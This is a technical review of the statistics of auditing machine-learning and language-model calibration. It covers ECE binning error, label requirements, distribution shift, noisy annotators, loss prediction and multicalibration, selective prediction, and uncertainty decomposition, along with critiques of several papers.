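Accuracy is a single number, but calibration depends on the accuracy at every confidence level. If an auditor checks 1,000 answers and 85% are correct, the standard error of that figure is 1.1 percentage points. To compute the ECE, the auditor sorts the answers into bins by confidence. The standard error within each bin is 3.6 points with ten bins of 100 answers, and 11 points with 100 bins of ten.

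These errors do not cancel out, because ECE averages the sizes of the gaps regardless of their direction. Even if the system is perfectly calibrated and all its confidence figures are close to 0.85, the measured ECE will average about 0.03 with ten bins and 0.09 with 100.

Wide bins can instead make the measured error too small. Suppose a system gives half its answers a confidence of 0.82 and is right on 92% of them, and gives the other half 0.88 and is right on 78%. The true ECE is 0.10. A single bin holding all of these answers has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 85%, so the measured ECE is zero.

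Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. They also show that for any choice of bins there is a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In a test on an image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

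### The cube-root rate

An auditor therefore has to choose a number of bins that is neither too small nor too large. *The Verification Tax* derives the best compromise for an auditor with $m$ labelled answers from a system with error rate $\varepsilon$. Let $\Delta(p)$ be the accuracy at confidence $p$ minus $p$ itself. The derivation assumes that this gap changes gradually:

$$|\Delta(p_1)-\Delta(p_2)|\le L\,|p_1-p_2|.$$

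The constant $L$ is the fastest rate at which the gap can change. If $L=1$, the gaps at two confidence levels 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.1.

Histogram binning divides the confidence scale into $B$ bins of equal width. Within a bin of width $1/B$, the gap varies by at most $L/B$, so averaging over the bin can hide an error of about that size. This is the bias. A typical bin contains $m/B$ answers, and the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome is at most about $\varepsilon$, which makes the sampling error of a bin's accuracy about $\sqrt{\varepsilon B/m}$. The total error is at most about

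$$\frac LB+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon B}{m}}.$$

More bins reduce the bias and increase the sampling error. The two are equal when $B=(L^2m/\varepsilon)^{1/3}$, and each is then

$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Because of the cube root, halving the error of a calibration estimate takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for an accuracy estimate. If the error rate is 15% and $L=1$, an auditor needs about 1,500 labels to estimate accuracy to within 0.01 and about 150,000 to estimate ECE equally precisely, ignoring constant factors.

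Wang also proves that no other method can do much better in the worst case, assuming that plenty of the system's confidence figures lie near $1-\varepsilon$. This lower bound has the same cube root but is smaller by a power of $\log m$, so the two results do not quite match, although the abstract states that they do. An appendix gives a proof without the logarithm, but the proof fails because all the cases the auditor must tell apart have the same ECE, and an auditor who always reported that value would be right every time.

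*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) had already found the same exponent for a different task, correcting a system's confidence figures with $n$ labels. The method sorts the answers into bins of equal size and replaces each confidence figure with the accuracy in its bin. The best number of bins grows like $n^{1/3}$. The mean squared distance between the corrected figures and the true accuracies then shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-2/3}$, so the typical distance shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/3}$. This result bounds the error that remains after correction, although Wang cites it as an upper bound for estimating ECE.

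### What the floor means on real benchmarks

*The Verification Tax* calls $(L\varepsilon/m)^{1/3}$ the verification floor. The table compares this floor, with $L=1$, to two standard errors of an accuracy estimate for MMLU, TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions), and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Benchmark | Questions | Error rate | Two standard errors of accuracy | Calibration floor |
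|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 15% | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 40% | 0.034 | 0.079 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 50% | 0.071 | 0.136 |

These floors are order-of-magnitude estimates, not thresholds for statistical significance. They assume that two unknown constants, $L$ and the factor in front of the cube root, equal one. Even the derivation above gives a total error of twice the floor. The error rates are also out of date, because Wang compares older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

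As the error rate falls, the floor falls more slowly. At 5% error, the MMLU floor would be 0.015, which is nearly a third of the error rate, compared with about a seventh at 15%. Wang argues that better models are harder to audit in this sense.

The paper also classes 77% of the comparisons between three models on individual MMLU subjects as noise, but it does this by comparing differences in accuracy with the floor for calibration. In professional law, for example, the models' accuracies range from 68% to 72% on 1,534 questions, and the paper classes this gap as noise because it is below the floor of 0.175. A gap of 4 points is about 2.4 standard errors for a difference in accuracy, so it is probably real.

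Wang also overstates how many labels it takes to check calibration within groups of people. He considers a medical system with an error rate of 5% and ten groups of patients, the smallest of which makes up 5% of cases. He calculates that an auditor would need 1.25 million labels to measure ECE to within 0.02 in every group, more than the roughly 700,000 available for medical imaging. His formula requires 6,250 labels per group, and a random sample of 125,000 cases would contain that many from the smallest group. Wang gets 1.25 million by adding up ten such samples, but a single sample can serve all ten groups.

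### Confidence figures that nobody can certify

The floor depends on $L$, which is hard to estimate. Two tables in *The Verification Tax* give estimates of 2.45 and 5.00 for the same model on the same benchmark. Kumar and colleagues argue that calibration error should be measurable from data without any untestable assumption about $L$.

If there is no limit on how fast accuracy can change with confidence, an auditor may learn almost nothing about the ECE from the labels. Suppose a system's confidence can be any number between 0.45 and 0.55, and no two answers have exactly the same confidence level. In one world, the system is right half the time at every level. In another, its answers at any exact level are either always right or always wrong, and the two kinds of level are mixed so finely that neighbouring levels are unrelated. In both worlds, the auditor sees one answer per level, and about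 half the answers are correct. But the ECE is close to zero in the first world and about 0.5 in the second. More labels do not help, because each new answer has a new confidence level.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, turn this difficulty into a theorem. Suppose that an auditor wants a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy at each confidence level, and wants it to be valid for every possible distribution of questions and outcomes. If the confidence figures are continuous, there is always some distribution for which the intervals have an average width of at least 0.45, however many labels the auditor has. It follows that no such guarantee is possible for temperature scaling or Platt scaling, two popular methods that correct confidence figures by passing them through a smooth curve. (The theorem does not affect conformal prediction, which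 outputs a set of candidate answers instead of a probability.)

Rounding the figures solves the problem, because each level then collects many labels. Gupta and colleagues prove that with $B$ levels and a failure probability of $\alpha$, the true accuracy at every level is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_b\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}}+\frac{3\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}$$

of the measured one, where $N_b$ is the number of labels at level $b$ and $\hat V_b$ is the variance of those labels. With ten levels, 1,000 labels at each and accuracy near 85%, an auditor can be 95% sure that all ten measured accuracies are within 6 percentage points of the truth. With 10,000 labels at each level, the margin is 1.5 points. These guarantees need no assumption about $L$. A language model that states its confidence in whole percentages already has only 101 levels.

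A developer can also combine rounding with a smooth curve. Kumar and colleagues fit the curve first and then replace its outputs in each bin with their average. Reaching a calibration error of $\delta$ with $B$ levels this way takes on the order of $B+1/\delta^2$ labels, compared with $B/\delta^2$ for histogram binning. For 100 levels and an error of 0.02, that is about 2,600 labels instead of 250,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The result is only about as well calibrated as the best curve in the family the developer chose, but the developer can measure its calibration error.

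### Detecting miscalibration and measuring it

An auditor may only need to know whether a system is miscalibrated, not by how much. Suppose a system gives every answer a confidence of 0.999. If it is calibrated, it errs on average once in 1,000 answers. If it errs twice as often, 200 checks will hardly show the difference, because the chance of finding no errors is 67%, compared with 82% for a calibrated system. In 10,000 checks, the auditor can expect about 20 errors instead of ten.

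*The Verification Tax* describes this as a phase transition at $m\varepsilon\approx1$, where the auditor can expect to see one error, and claims that no method can detect miscalibration below that point. But the proof covers only miscalibration about as large as the error rate. A system that is right 99.9% of the time but gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 is easy to catch. If that confidence were accurate, ten correct answers in a row would have a chance of less than one in 1,000, and $m\varepsilon$ is only 0.01 after ten answers.

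Measuring calibration error takes more labels than detecting it. For a system with an error rate of 0.001, detecting it takes about 1,000 labels if the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same at every confidence level. Measuring ECE to within 0.001 takes about $L/\varepsilon^2$ labels, or a million when $L=1$.

Detection becomes harder if the gap varies with confidence, because overconfidence at one level can offset underconfidence at another. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for this situation. The test sorts the answers into bins by confidence, using several bin widths, and adds up the squared gaps for each width. Even a calibrated system has some gaps by chance, so the test rejects the claim that the system is calibrated if the total for at least one width is above the range that chance alone would produce.

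Lee and colleagues prove that no test can work if the gap is only known to be continuous, because it could rise and fall too quickly for any finite sample to reveal. Their test works if the gap is smooth enough. They also show how to turn calibration testing into telling two distributions apart, for which Yuri Ingster had found the best possible rate in the 1980s. For distributions whose densities change at a limited rate, as $\Delta$ does here, the smallest detectable difference shrinks like $n^{-2/5}$. With 10,000 labels and constants set to one, that difference is 0.025. The error in measuring ECE is of order $n^{-1/3}$, or 0.046 with the same labels and constants.

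Squared gaps are easier to work with because the auditor can estimate how much chance contributes to them and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues analyse a formula from meteorology that does this. For a system with $B$ confidence levels, the usual estimate of the squared calibration error needs a number of labels proportional to $B$, while the corrected estimate needs a number proportional to $\sqrt B$. With 100 levels, the corrected estimate needs roughly a tenth as many labels. They also offer a similar correction for ECE. It worked well in their experiments, but they have no proof for it.

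### Choosing which answers to check

An auditor who can see the confidence figures first could choose which confidence levels to check, instead of labelling answers at random as assumed so far. *The Verification Tax* claims that this reduces the error from $(L\varepsilon/m)^{1/3}$ to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$, which does not depend on $L$. For 10,000 labels, an error rate of 16% and $L=2.5$, the claimed reduction is from 0.034 to 0.004.

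In the proposed method, the auditor first checks a grid of confidence levels to find out whether the system is overconfident or underconfident at each, then uses the remaining labels on the levels where the direction is clear. When the direction is known, the auditor doesn't have to take absolute values, so random errors can cancel out.

The proof assumes that only a few levels will remain unclear because there is a limit on how fast the gap can change. But that limit does not stop the gap from staying close to zero. If a system is overconfident by half a percentage point at some levels and underconfident by half a point at others, every level may remain unclear. The claimed rate is therefore unproved in the worst case.

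Wang's experiment does not fill this gap. With 2,000 chosen labels from MMLU, the estimation errors for three models were between 0.0077 and 0.0092, close to the prediction, but these models were very overconfident. Llama-4-Maverick had an ECE of 0.262 and an error rate of 0.273, and the two would be equal for a system that was certain of every answer. When a system is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, which an auditor can estimate from random checks about as easily as accuracy.

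Choosing which answers to check is still useful when an auditor cares about one part of the confidence scale. Suppose a company accepts answers without review if their confidence is at least 0.8, and only 1% of answers fall between 0.78 and 0.82. A random sample of 10,000 answers would contain about 100 from that range. An auditor who samples only from the range can check 1,000 of them with a tenth as many labels, but must still choose them at random.

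### When the questions change

Labels describe the questions and facts from when the auditor collected them. The system that named the mayor of every town would have passed any audit the day before the elections, but the labels from that audit would have been useless a day later. No check of the new answers can detect this without new labels, by the same two-worlds argument that rules out label-free estimates. An auditor can reuse old labels only by assuming that something has stayed the same.

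One such assumption, known as covariate shift, is that the mix of questions changes but the system's chance of being right on each question stays the same. Suppose an auditor has 900 labels on law questions, on which the system is 95% accurate, and 100 on medical questions, on which it is 70% accurate, for an overall accuracy of 92.5%. If the system moves to a clinic where half the questions are medical, the auditor can give more weight to the medical labels and estimate an accuracy of 82.5%. Because this estimate depends heavily on only 100 labels, the standard error rises from 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points. If none of the old questions had been medical, no weighting could have corrected the estimate for the clinic.

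Gupta and colleagues prove that this kind of weighting also works for calibration with binned confidence figures, as long as the auditor knows how much more or less common each kind of question has become. The auditor can often estimate this from unlabelled questions alone, but cannot use them to check whether the system's accuracy on each kind has stayed the same. That assumption failed when the mayors lost.

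Sun and colleagues study label shift, in which the proportion of correct answers changes but correct answers as a group look the same as before, as do incorrect ones. Suppose a system was right on 80% of old questions and is right on 50% of new ones. The odds that an answer is right have fallen from 4 to 1 to even, so Bayes' rule divides the odds behind every confidence figure by four. A calibrated 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1, becomes 2.25 to 1, or about 0.69. The auditor needs new labels only to estimate the new proportion and can reuse the old ones for everything else. Reducing the mean squared error of the confidence figures to 0.0001 takes on the order of 10,000 new labels this way, compared with a million when starting from nothing.

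### When the labels are wrong

The $3/n$ rule sets the upper limit on the error rate too low if the checker misses some errors. If the checker overlooks one error in five, 300 apparently clean answers allow an error rate of up to 1.25% instead of 1%.

The effect on calibration can be worse. Suppose a system gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. An annotator marks 90% of the correct answers as correct, but also 20% of the incorrect ones. The annotator marks $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.2=83\%$ of all answers as correct, so the system appears to have a calibration error of 0.07. A perfect annotator would produce the same 83% for a system that was right 83% of the time. Having the same annotator mark more answers cannot distinguish these two cases.

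*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that one annotator's labels are generally not enough to determine that annotator's error rates, so they do not determine the system's calibration error either. Taking the average or majority verdict of a fixed group of annotators does not generally remove the bias.

If the auditor does know the annotator's error rates, the correction is simple. Let $a$ be the chance that the annotator marks an incorrect answer as correct, and $b$ the chance that the annotator marks a correct answer as correct. The auditor replaces each mark $A$, which is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", with

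$$U=\frac{A-a}{b-a}.$$

In the example, "correct" counts as 1.14 and "incorrect" as −0.29, and the average is 0.9, as it should be. The corrected marks vary more than true labels would, so the auditor needs a little over three times as many marks as true labels for the same precision.

An auditor can work out these error rates if two annotators mark the same answers. Hanada and Futami divide the answers into a low-confidence group and a high-confidence group. In each group, the auditor records how often the first annotator marks an answer as correct, how often the second does, and how often both do. These six frequencies give six equations in six unknowns: two error rates for each annotator and the true accuracy in each group. The equations have a unique solution if both annotators are better than chance and the two groups differ in accuracy. With three or more informative annotators, the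 auditor does not need the groups.

The method also assumes that the annotators make mistakes independently and are no more likely to misjudge confident answers than hesitant ones. Both assumptions are doubtful for language models. Two models trained on similar text may repeat the same false claim, and their agreement would then count as evidence that the claim is true. A confident answer may also contain an error that is hard for an annotator to spot.

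## Whether a system can predict its own errors better than its confidence already does

A developer can use labels to train a second program, called a loss predictor, to estimate the system's loss on each new input. The loss is the penalty for a prediction, such as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The system's confidence already implies an estimate of this loss, so a loss predictor is useful only if it is more accurate than that estimate. Gollakota and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the confidence figures themselves could be improved.

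### The estimate that is already there

A stated probability of $p$ implies an expected squared loss of $p(1-p)$. Suppose a model looks at photographs of animals and predicts whether a randomly chosen person will say "cat". It states 0.9 for every photograph. Half the photographs are sharp, and everyone says "cat". The other half are blurred, and 80% of people say "cat". Overall, 90% of people say "cat", so the model is perfectly calibrated.

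| Photographs | Stated probability | True probability | Model's implied loss | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Blurred | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| All | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The implied loss is right on average but wrong for both sharp and blurred photographs. A loss predictor that detects blur can do better by predicting 0.01 for the sharp ones and 0.17 for the blurred ones.

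Gollakota and colleagues define a loss predictor's advantage as the mean squared error of the model's own loss estimate minus that of the loss predictor. The loss on a photograph is 0.01 if the person says "cat" and 0.81 otherwise. The model's constant estimate of 0.09 has a mean squared error of 0.0576, and the better predictor has one of 0.0512. The advantage is only 0.0064 because most of the variation in loss comes from which person answers, which no loss predictor can predict.

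### What a better loss estimate reveals

For an outcome $y$ of 1 or 0,

$$(y-p)^2-p(1-p)=(1-2p)(y-p).$$

The left side is the actual loss minus the model's own estimate of it. The right side is the prediction error, $y-p$, multiplied by $1-2p$, which depends only on $p$. Anything that predicts the left side therefore predicts whether $p$ is too high or too low. On blurred photographs the loss tends to exceed the model's estimate of 0.09, and $1-2p$ is $-0.8$, so $y-p$ must be negative on average and the model should lower its stated probability. Changing the stated probabilities to 1.0 and 0.8 reduces the average loss from 0.09 to 0.08. The model's new implied losses, 0 and 0.16, are exactly right, so the loss predictor no longer has an advantage.

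The original model was calibrated overall but not on blurred photographs. Multicalibration is the stronger requirement that a system be calibrated within every group in a specified collection, as well as overall. Gollakota and colleagues measure how far a model falls short with a set $\mathcal C$ of weight functions, each of which gives every input a weight between $-1$ and 1:

$$\mathrm{MCE}=\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\bigl|\mathbb E[(y-p)\,c]\bigr|.$$

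They build each weight function from a candidate loss predictor, by multiplying its disagreement with the model's own estimate by $1-2p$. Their main theorem then states that

$$\tfrac12\,(\text{best advantage})\ \le\ \mathrm{MCE}\ \le\ \sqrt{\text{best advantage}},$$

where the right-hand side allows a slightly larger set of loss predictors. If the only candidate in the photograph example is the predictor that states 0.01 and 0.17, the MCE is 0.0064, and the theorem places it between 0.0032 and 0.08. The square root makes the upper bound loose. Even if the best advantage is only 0.0001, the MCE could be as high as 0.01.

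The theorem holds at several levels of access:

| What the loss predictor can use | What an advantage reveals |
|---|---|
| The stated probability only | Ordinary miscalibration |
| The stated probability and the input | Miscalibration in groups that the input identifies |
| Also the model's internal representation of the input | Miscalibration in groups that the model's own computations identify |
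| Also outside information | Miscalibration in groups that the model may have had no means of identifying |

A predictor given only the stated probability has no advantage in the photograph example, because that probability is always 0.9. It would have an advantage with the two-level system from the start of the report, which was right on only 80% of the answers it gave with 0.9 confidence.

A powerful enough loss predictor could recompute the model's internal representation from the input, so access to that representation mainly saves computation. Outside information can't be computed from the input. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model trained on X-rays from many other hospitals. The hospital's own doctors' notes and patient histories may show where the model errs, using information that isn't in the X-ray.

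### A second output for predicting errors

Some developers train a network with two outputs, one for the prediction and one for its expected loss. By the theorem, if the second output of a finished classifier predicts the loss clearly better than $p(1-p)$, the first output fails to use information that the network has already computed. Ideally, then, the second output is redundant once training is finished, though it may help during training by revealing groups on which the predictions are poor. The second output is also useful for tasks such as outlining objects in an image, where the prediction may not imply any estimate of its own loss.

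The same reasoning applies to a language model if $p$ is its confidence in an answer and $y$ records whether the answer is correct. If a probe (a small predictor trained on the model's internal activations) predicts the loss better than the estimate implied by the stated confidence, the model could have stated a better confidence, though it could not necessarily have given a better answer.

The test cannot detect errors in confidence at $p=0.5$, where the factor $1-2p$ is zero. This is why the earlier predictor that always states 1/2 forecasts its own loss perfectly, however poor its probabilities are. The test is also weak near 0.5. At 0.6, for example, the factor is a quarter of its size at 0.9. Gollakota and colleagues suggest repeating the test with several strictly proper scoring rules, because each fails at a different probability. An auditor can also predict whether an answer is wrong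 instead of predicting its squared loss. The system's own estimate is then one minus its confidence, which differs from the outcome by exactly the error in the confidence, so the test can detect errors at every probability.

Different users may care about different losses, and training a loss predictor for each would take a lot of computation. The model's own estimate can be computed from $p$ alone for every proper loss, without further training. Gollakota and colleagues prove that a developer can train a single model whose own estimates are nearly as accurate as those of the best candidate loss predictor, for every proper loss that changes at a limited rate. The proof assumes a learning algorithm that can find any sizeable pattern the candidates can express.

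### Tests on banking data

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two public data sets, Credit Default and Bank Marketing. They trained six kinds of model to make yes-or-no predictions, and four kinds of loss predictor that could use both the inputs and the model's probability. They also measured each model's calibration error within groups of customers defined by features such as occupation, education and gender, using 13 groups in Credit Default and 15 in Bank Marketing. They took the largest error in any group as the model's multicalibration error.

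The loss predictors had a greater advantage when this error was larger. For the three models with poor overall calibration (a decision tree, a support vector machine and naive Bayes), the advantage was also greater in the groups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and a small neural network, the advantage was negligible in every group.

These results agree with the theorem but do not test it directly, because the researchers chose the groups by hand, while the theorem uses weights that come from the loss predictors. The models are also far simpler than a language model. Still, the loss predictors' negligible advantage on the better models shows that a loss predictor can add almost nothing to the model's own confidence, even when it has access to every input.

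### Answering only the surest cases

Many users care less about the size of each error than about which answers to accept. In selective prediction, a system answers only the questions on which its confidence is highest, and the share it answers is its coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such systems with an ideal selector that accepts every correct answer before any incorrect one. If a system is right on a fraction $a$ of all questions, the ideal selector's accuracy at coverage $c$ is 1 when $c \le a$ and $a/c$ when $c > a$. The selective-classification gap is the ideal selector's accuracy minus the system's accuracy at the same coverage.

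Suppose the model with the photographs always answers "cat" with confidence 0.9. It can then only choose at random which photographs to answer, so it is right 90% of the time at any coverage.

| Coverage | Ideal selector | Selector that knows the true probabilities | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% | 91.1% | 90% |

The gap is 10 percentage points in both rows, but the causes differ. At 50% coverage, the whole gap comes from ranking error, since the model could have chosen only sharp photographs. At 90% coverage, better ranking would close only 1.1 points of it. The other 8.9 are due to chance, because nobody can tell in advance which people will disagree about a blurred photograph.

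Rabanser and Papernot list five causes of the gap: randomness in the outcomes, limits of the model, ranking error, small samples, and practical problems such as distribution shift. Their theorem bounds the gap by the sum of the corresponding terms, but the bound can fail as printed. Suppose every input has a 40% chance of the outcome "yes" and a classifier always answers "yes". At 40% coverage the gap is 0.6, while the randomness term is 0.4 and the others are zero. The term for the model's limits is zero whenever the classifier answers "yes", even if "no" would be better.

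The bound holds if that term is replaced with the shortfall from the best possible answer, which is 0.2 here. But the chance and model terms then add up to the error rate among the accepted answers. That rate is never smaller than the gap, so the ranking term is unnecessary. The five causes are a useful checklist, but adding their sizes does not give an error budget.

### Better calibration without better selection

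Correcting a system's confidence figures often does little to improve selection because it leaves the ranking error unchanged. Any correction that keeps the answers in the same order also keeps the same answers above the cut-off. Histogram binning can make selection worse because it gives the same figure to answers that previously had different ones.

Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities, is a partial exception. It never changes how questions rank by confidence when there are two possible answers, but it can when there are three. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which the top probabilities on two questions are 0.576 and 0.512 at $T=1$, but 0.411 and 0.428 at $T=3$. They argue that such swaps are very rare because they happen only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't follow, because two questions that have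 swapped stay swapped until their top probabilities cross again.

Their experiments are better evidence that the effect is small. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, temperature scaling improved calibration for three kinds of network but left the gap nearly unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most. A smaller test with the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a Google language model, showed the same pattern.

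Rabanser and Papernot also averaged Gemma 3's gap over all coverage levels on MMLU. The average was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version. For the smaller version, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. They attribute this difference to chance in the outcomes. But they sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on them, and a question may cause disagreement because it is hard rather than because its outcome depends on chance.

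Loss prediction can help diagnose ranking error. Rabanser and Papernot trained loss predictors on the internal features of image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, the predictors' advantage hardly changed during training. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably for ordinary networks, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed close to its initial level for averaged networks. On photographs of 196 types of car, the advantage was small only for the averaged networks.

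But a small advantage does not guarantee good selection. Rabanser and Papernot claim that ranking error is at most $\sqrt{2\times\text{advantage}}$ at every coverage, but their proof omits a division by the coverage. Suppose 1% of a system's answers are certain to be right, the rest are right half the time, and the system gives all of them a confidence of 0.505. The best possible advantage in predicting which answers are wrong is about 0.0025, so the claimed limit on ranking error is 0.07. If the system answers only 1% of questions, choosing the best 1% would give 100% accuracy, but choosing by confidence gives only 50.5%. The problem matters most for systems that answer very few questions.

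### Ignorance and chance

A loss predictor finds errors only where its information distinguishes one kind of input from another. If the blur in some photographs were invisible and nobody had recorded which ones were blurred, 0.9 would be the best available probability. It would still be useful to know whether 0.9 was the true probability for each photograph or an average of different probabilities. Researchers call uncertainty due to chance aleatoric and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge epistemic.

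Single outcomes are not enough, in general, to tell whether a prediction is uncertain because the outcome is random or because the model lacks information. Suppose a model predicts the tosses of many coins that look alike, and each coin is tossed once. In one world, every coin is fair. In another, half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. Both worlds produce heads half the time, so a prediction of 0.5 is calibrated in both. No further information would improve the prediction in the first world, but learning which kind of coin is being tossed would settle the outcome in the second.

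Some developers have tried to train models to report their ignorance directly. Instead of a single probability, the model outputs a distribution $Q$ over possible probabilities $\theta$, and a wide $Q$ is supposed to mean that it knows little. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show why common training methods do not produce this result. One method penalises the model by its average loss over $Q$. For squared loss and an outcome $y$, this is

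$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}\,(\theta-y)^2=(\bar\theta-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}(Q),$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the mean of $Q$. Any spread in $Q$ adds to the penalty, whatever the outcome. The model therefore does best by claiming to be certain of a single value. After seven heads in ten tosses of one coin, it would claim to know that the coin's chance of heads is exactly 0.7.

Developers often add a second penalty, with a weight $\lambda$, for moving away from a uniform $Q$. Bengs and colleagues prove that if $\lambda$ is too small the model still claims certainty from the start, and if $\lambda$ is too large it remains uncertain however much data it sees. They also simulated a fair coin and measured the spread of $Q$ by its entropy, which is 0 for complete certainty and 9.967 for a uniform distribution:

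| Weight $\lambda$ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.382 | 4.869 | 1.575 |
| 10 | 9.958 | 8.190 | 4.870 |

With $\lambda=10$, the model claims about as much ignorance after 100,000 tosses as it does after 1,000 with $\lambda=0.1$. The developer's choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines how much ignorance the model reports. (The table seems to come from a slightly different loss. The loss in the paper applies the second penalty once per toss, so $Q$ should not narrow as the tosses accumulate.)

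The proofs cover only these two families of loss. Bengs and colleagues do identify a more general difficulty, which is that outcomes can be used to check a predicted probability but provide no true value for how much the model doesn't know. A Bayesian model can still estimate this, but the estimate depends on its prior.

### Two answers to the same question

A second independent outcome for the same input supplies some of the missing information. If each coin is tossed twice, fair coins land heads both times in a quarter of cases, while the mixture of two-headed and two-tailed coins does so in half. Similarly, the developer can ask two people about each photograph. Both say "cat" for all the sharp photographs and for $0.8^2=64\%$ of the blurred ones, or 82% overall. If the true probability were 0.9 for every photograph, both would say "cat" for 81%. The difference, $0.82-0.81=0.01$, is the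 variance of the true probabilities.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this calculation into a training method. The model learns to predict both answers and is shown the first before it predicts the second. In the photograph example, its probability of "cat" rises from 0.9 to $0.82/0.9\approx0.911$ after one person has said "cat". If the model already predicted the true probability for each photograph, seeing the first answer would not change its prediction, so the size of the change measures its uncertainty about the true probability.

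Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if it reports both the average true probability and the correct variance among the inputs that it cannot tell apart. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of answers, so a developer can train for it with an ordinary proper scoring rule. If a second-order calibrated model reports a variance of 0.01, at least 95% of the true probabilities are within 0.45 of the stated one. That guarantee is very cautious, because the actual distance is 0.1 for every photograph. For yes-or-no outcomes, a developer can use a separate set of pairs to correct a model that is not second-order calibrated, without assuming anything about how the true probabilities depend on the inputs.

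Different sets of true probabilities can give the same results for pairs of answers. The same 82% would result if one photograph in 82 never received the answer "cat" and the rest had a true probability of 0.911. Three answers per photograph can tell the two cases apart, because all three people would say "cat" 75.6% of the time in the original case and 74.7% in the new one. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends this to $k$ answers, which determine the averages of the first $k$ powers of the true probability. If the model's calibration error on groups of $k$ answers is $\epsilon$, its estimate of the average $i$-th power is off by at most $i\epsilon/2$.

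### What training on pairs achieves

Johnson and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labelled each image. The true probability of a label is the share of people who chose it. The table compares each method's estimate of its squared error with its actual squared error, both summed over the ten labels. In the harder version, the researchers added classes and scrambled the central pixels.

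| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating all uncertainty as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Training on pairs (better of two models) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

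The eight networks' actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but they disagreed no more than on the easier one. Networks with the same weakness can all give the same wrong probability. Evidential deep learning, one of the methods that Bengs and colleagues criticise, underestimated its error here by a factor of eight or more.

The method can also distinguish uncertainty about the answer from variation in wording. Suppose a language model gives a sentence about a digit of π a probability of 0.1, either because there are ten equally likely wordings of the correct digit or because ten digits are equally likely, each with one wording. If the model is then given that sentence as one expert's answer, the probability it assigns to a second expert writing the same sentence stays at 0.1 in the first case and rises to 1 in the second. Johnson and colleagues divide the probability before by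 the probability after, which gives 1 and 0.1. They prove that, for a model that is calibrated on pairs of answers, one minus the average ratio is an upper limit on how often the model writes something that no expert would.

Researchers trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π and sampled 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually within the limit. But the ratio, which should never exceed 1, was occasionally 10,000 or more, mostly for malformed sentences. The guarantee depends on calibration over all pairs of sentences, which is hard to achieve even in a small artificial task.

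Training on pairs also requires two answers that are independent given the input. If two experts share a misconception, their agreement makes the model look knowledgeable when it has only learned to repeat them. A one-off event such as an election has only one outcome, so it can't supply a pair. If the label is whether a particular answer is correct, a second accurate label only repeats the first. The true probability is then 0 or 1, so all the uncertainty is ignorance, and for a calibrated system $p(1-p)$ already measures it.

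## What training can teach a model about its own errors

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This tends to produce calibrated probabilities, even though developers don't aim for them. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks prefer, and often makes the probabilities less well calibrated.

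### Why minimising a proper loss tends to produce calibration

Pretraining minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, so a model that stated every true probability would have the lowest possible loss. No real model gets close to that, but calibration requires much less. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove that a system is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of its stated probabilities would lower its average loss. An adjustment replaces each stated probability with another based on that probability alone, such as changing every 0.9 to 0.8.

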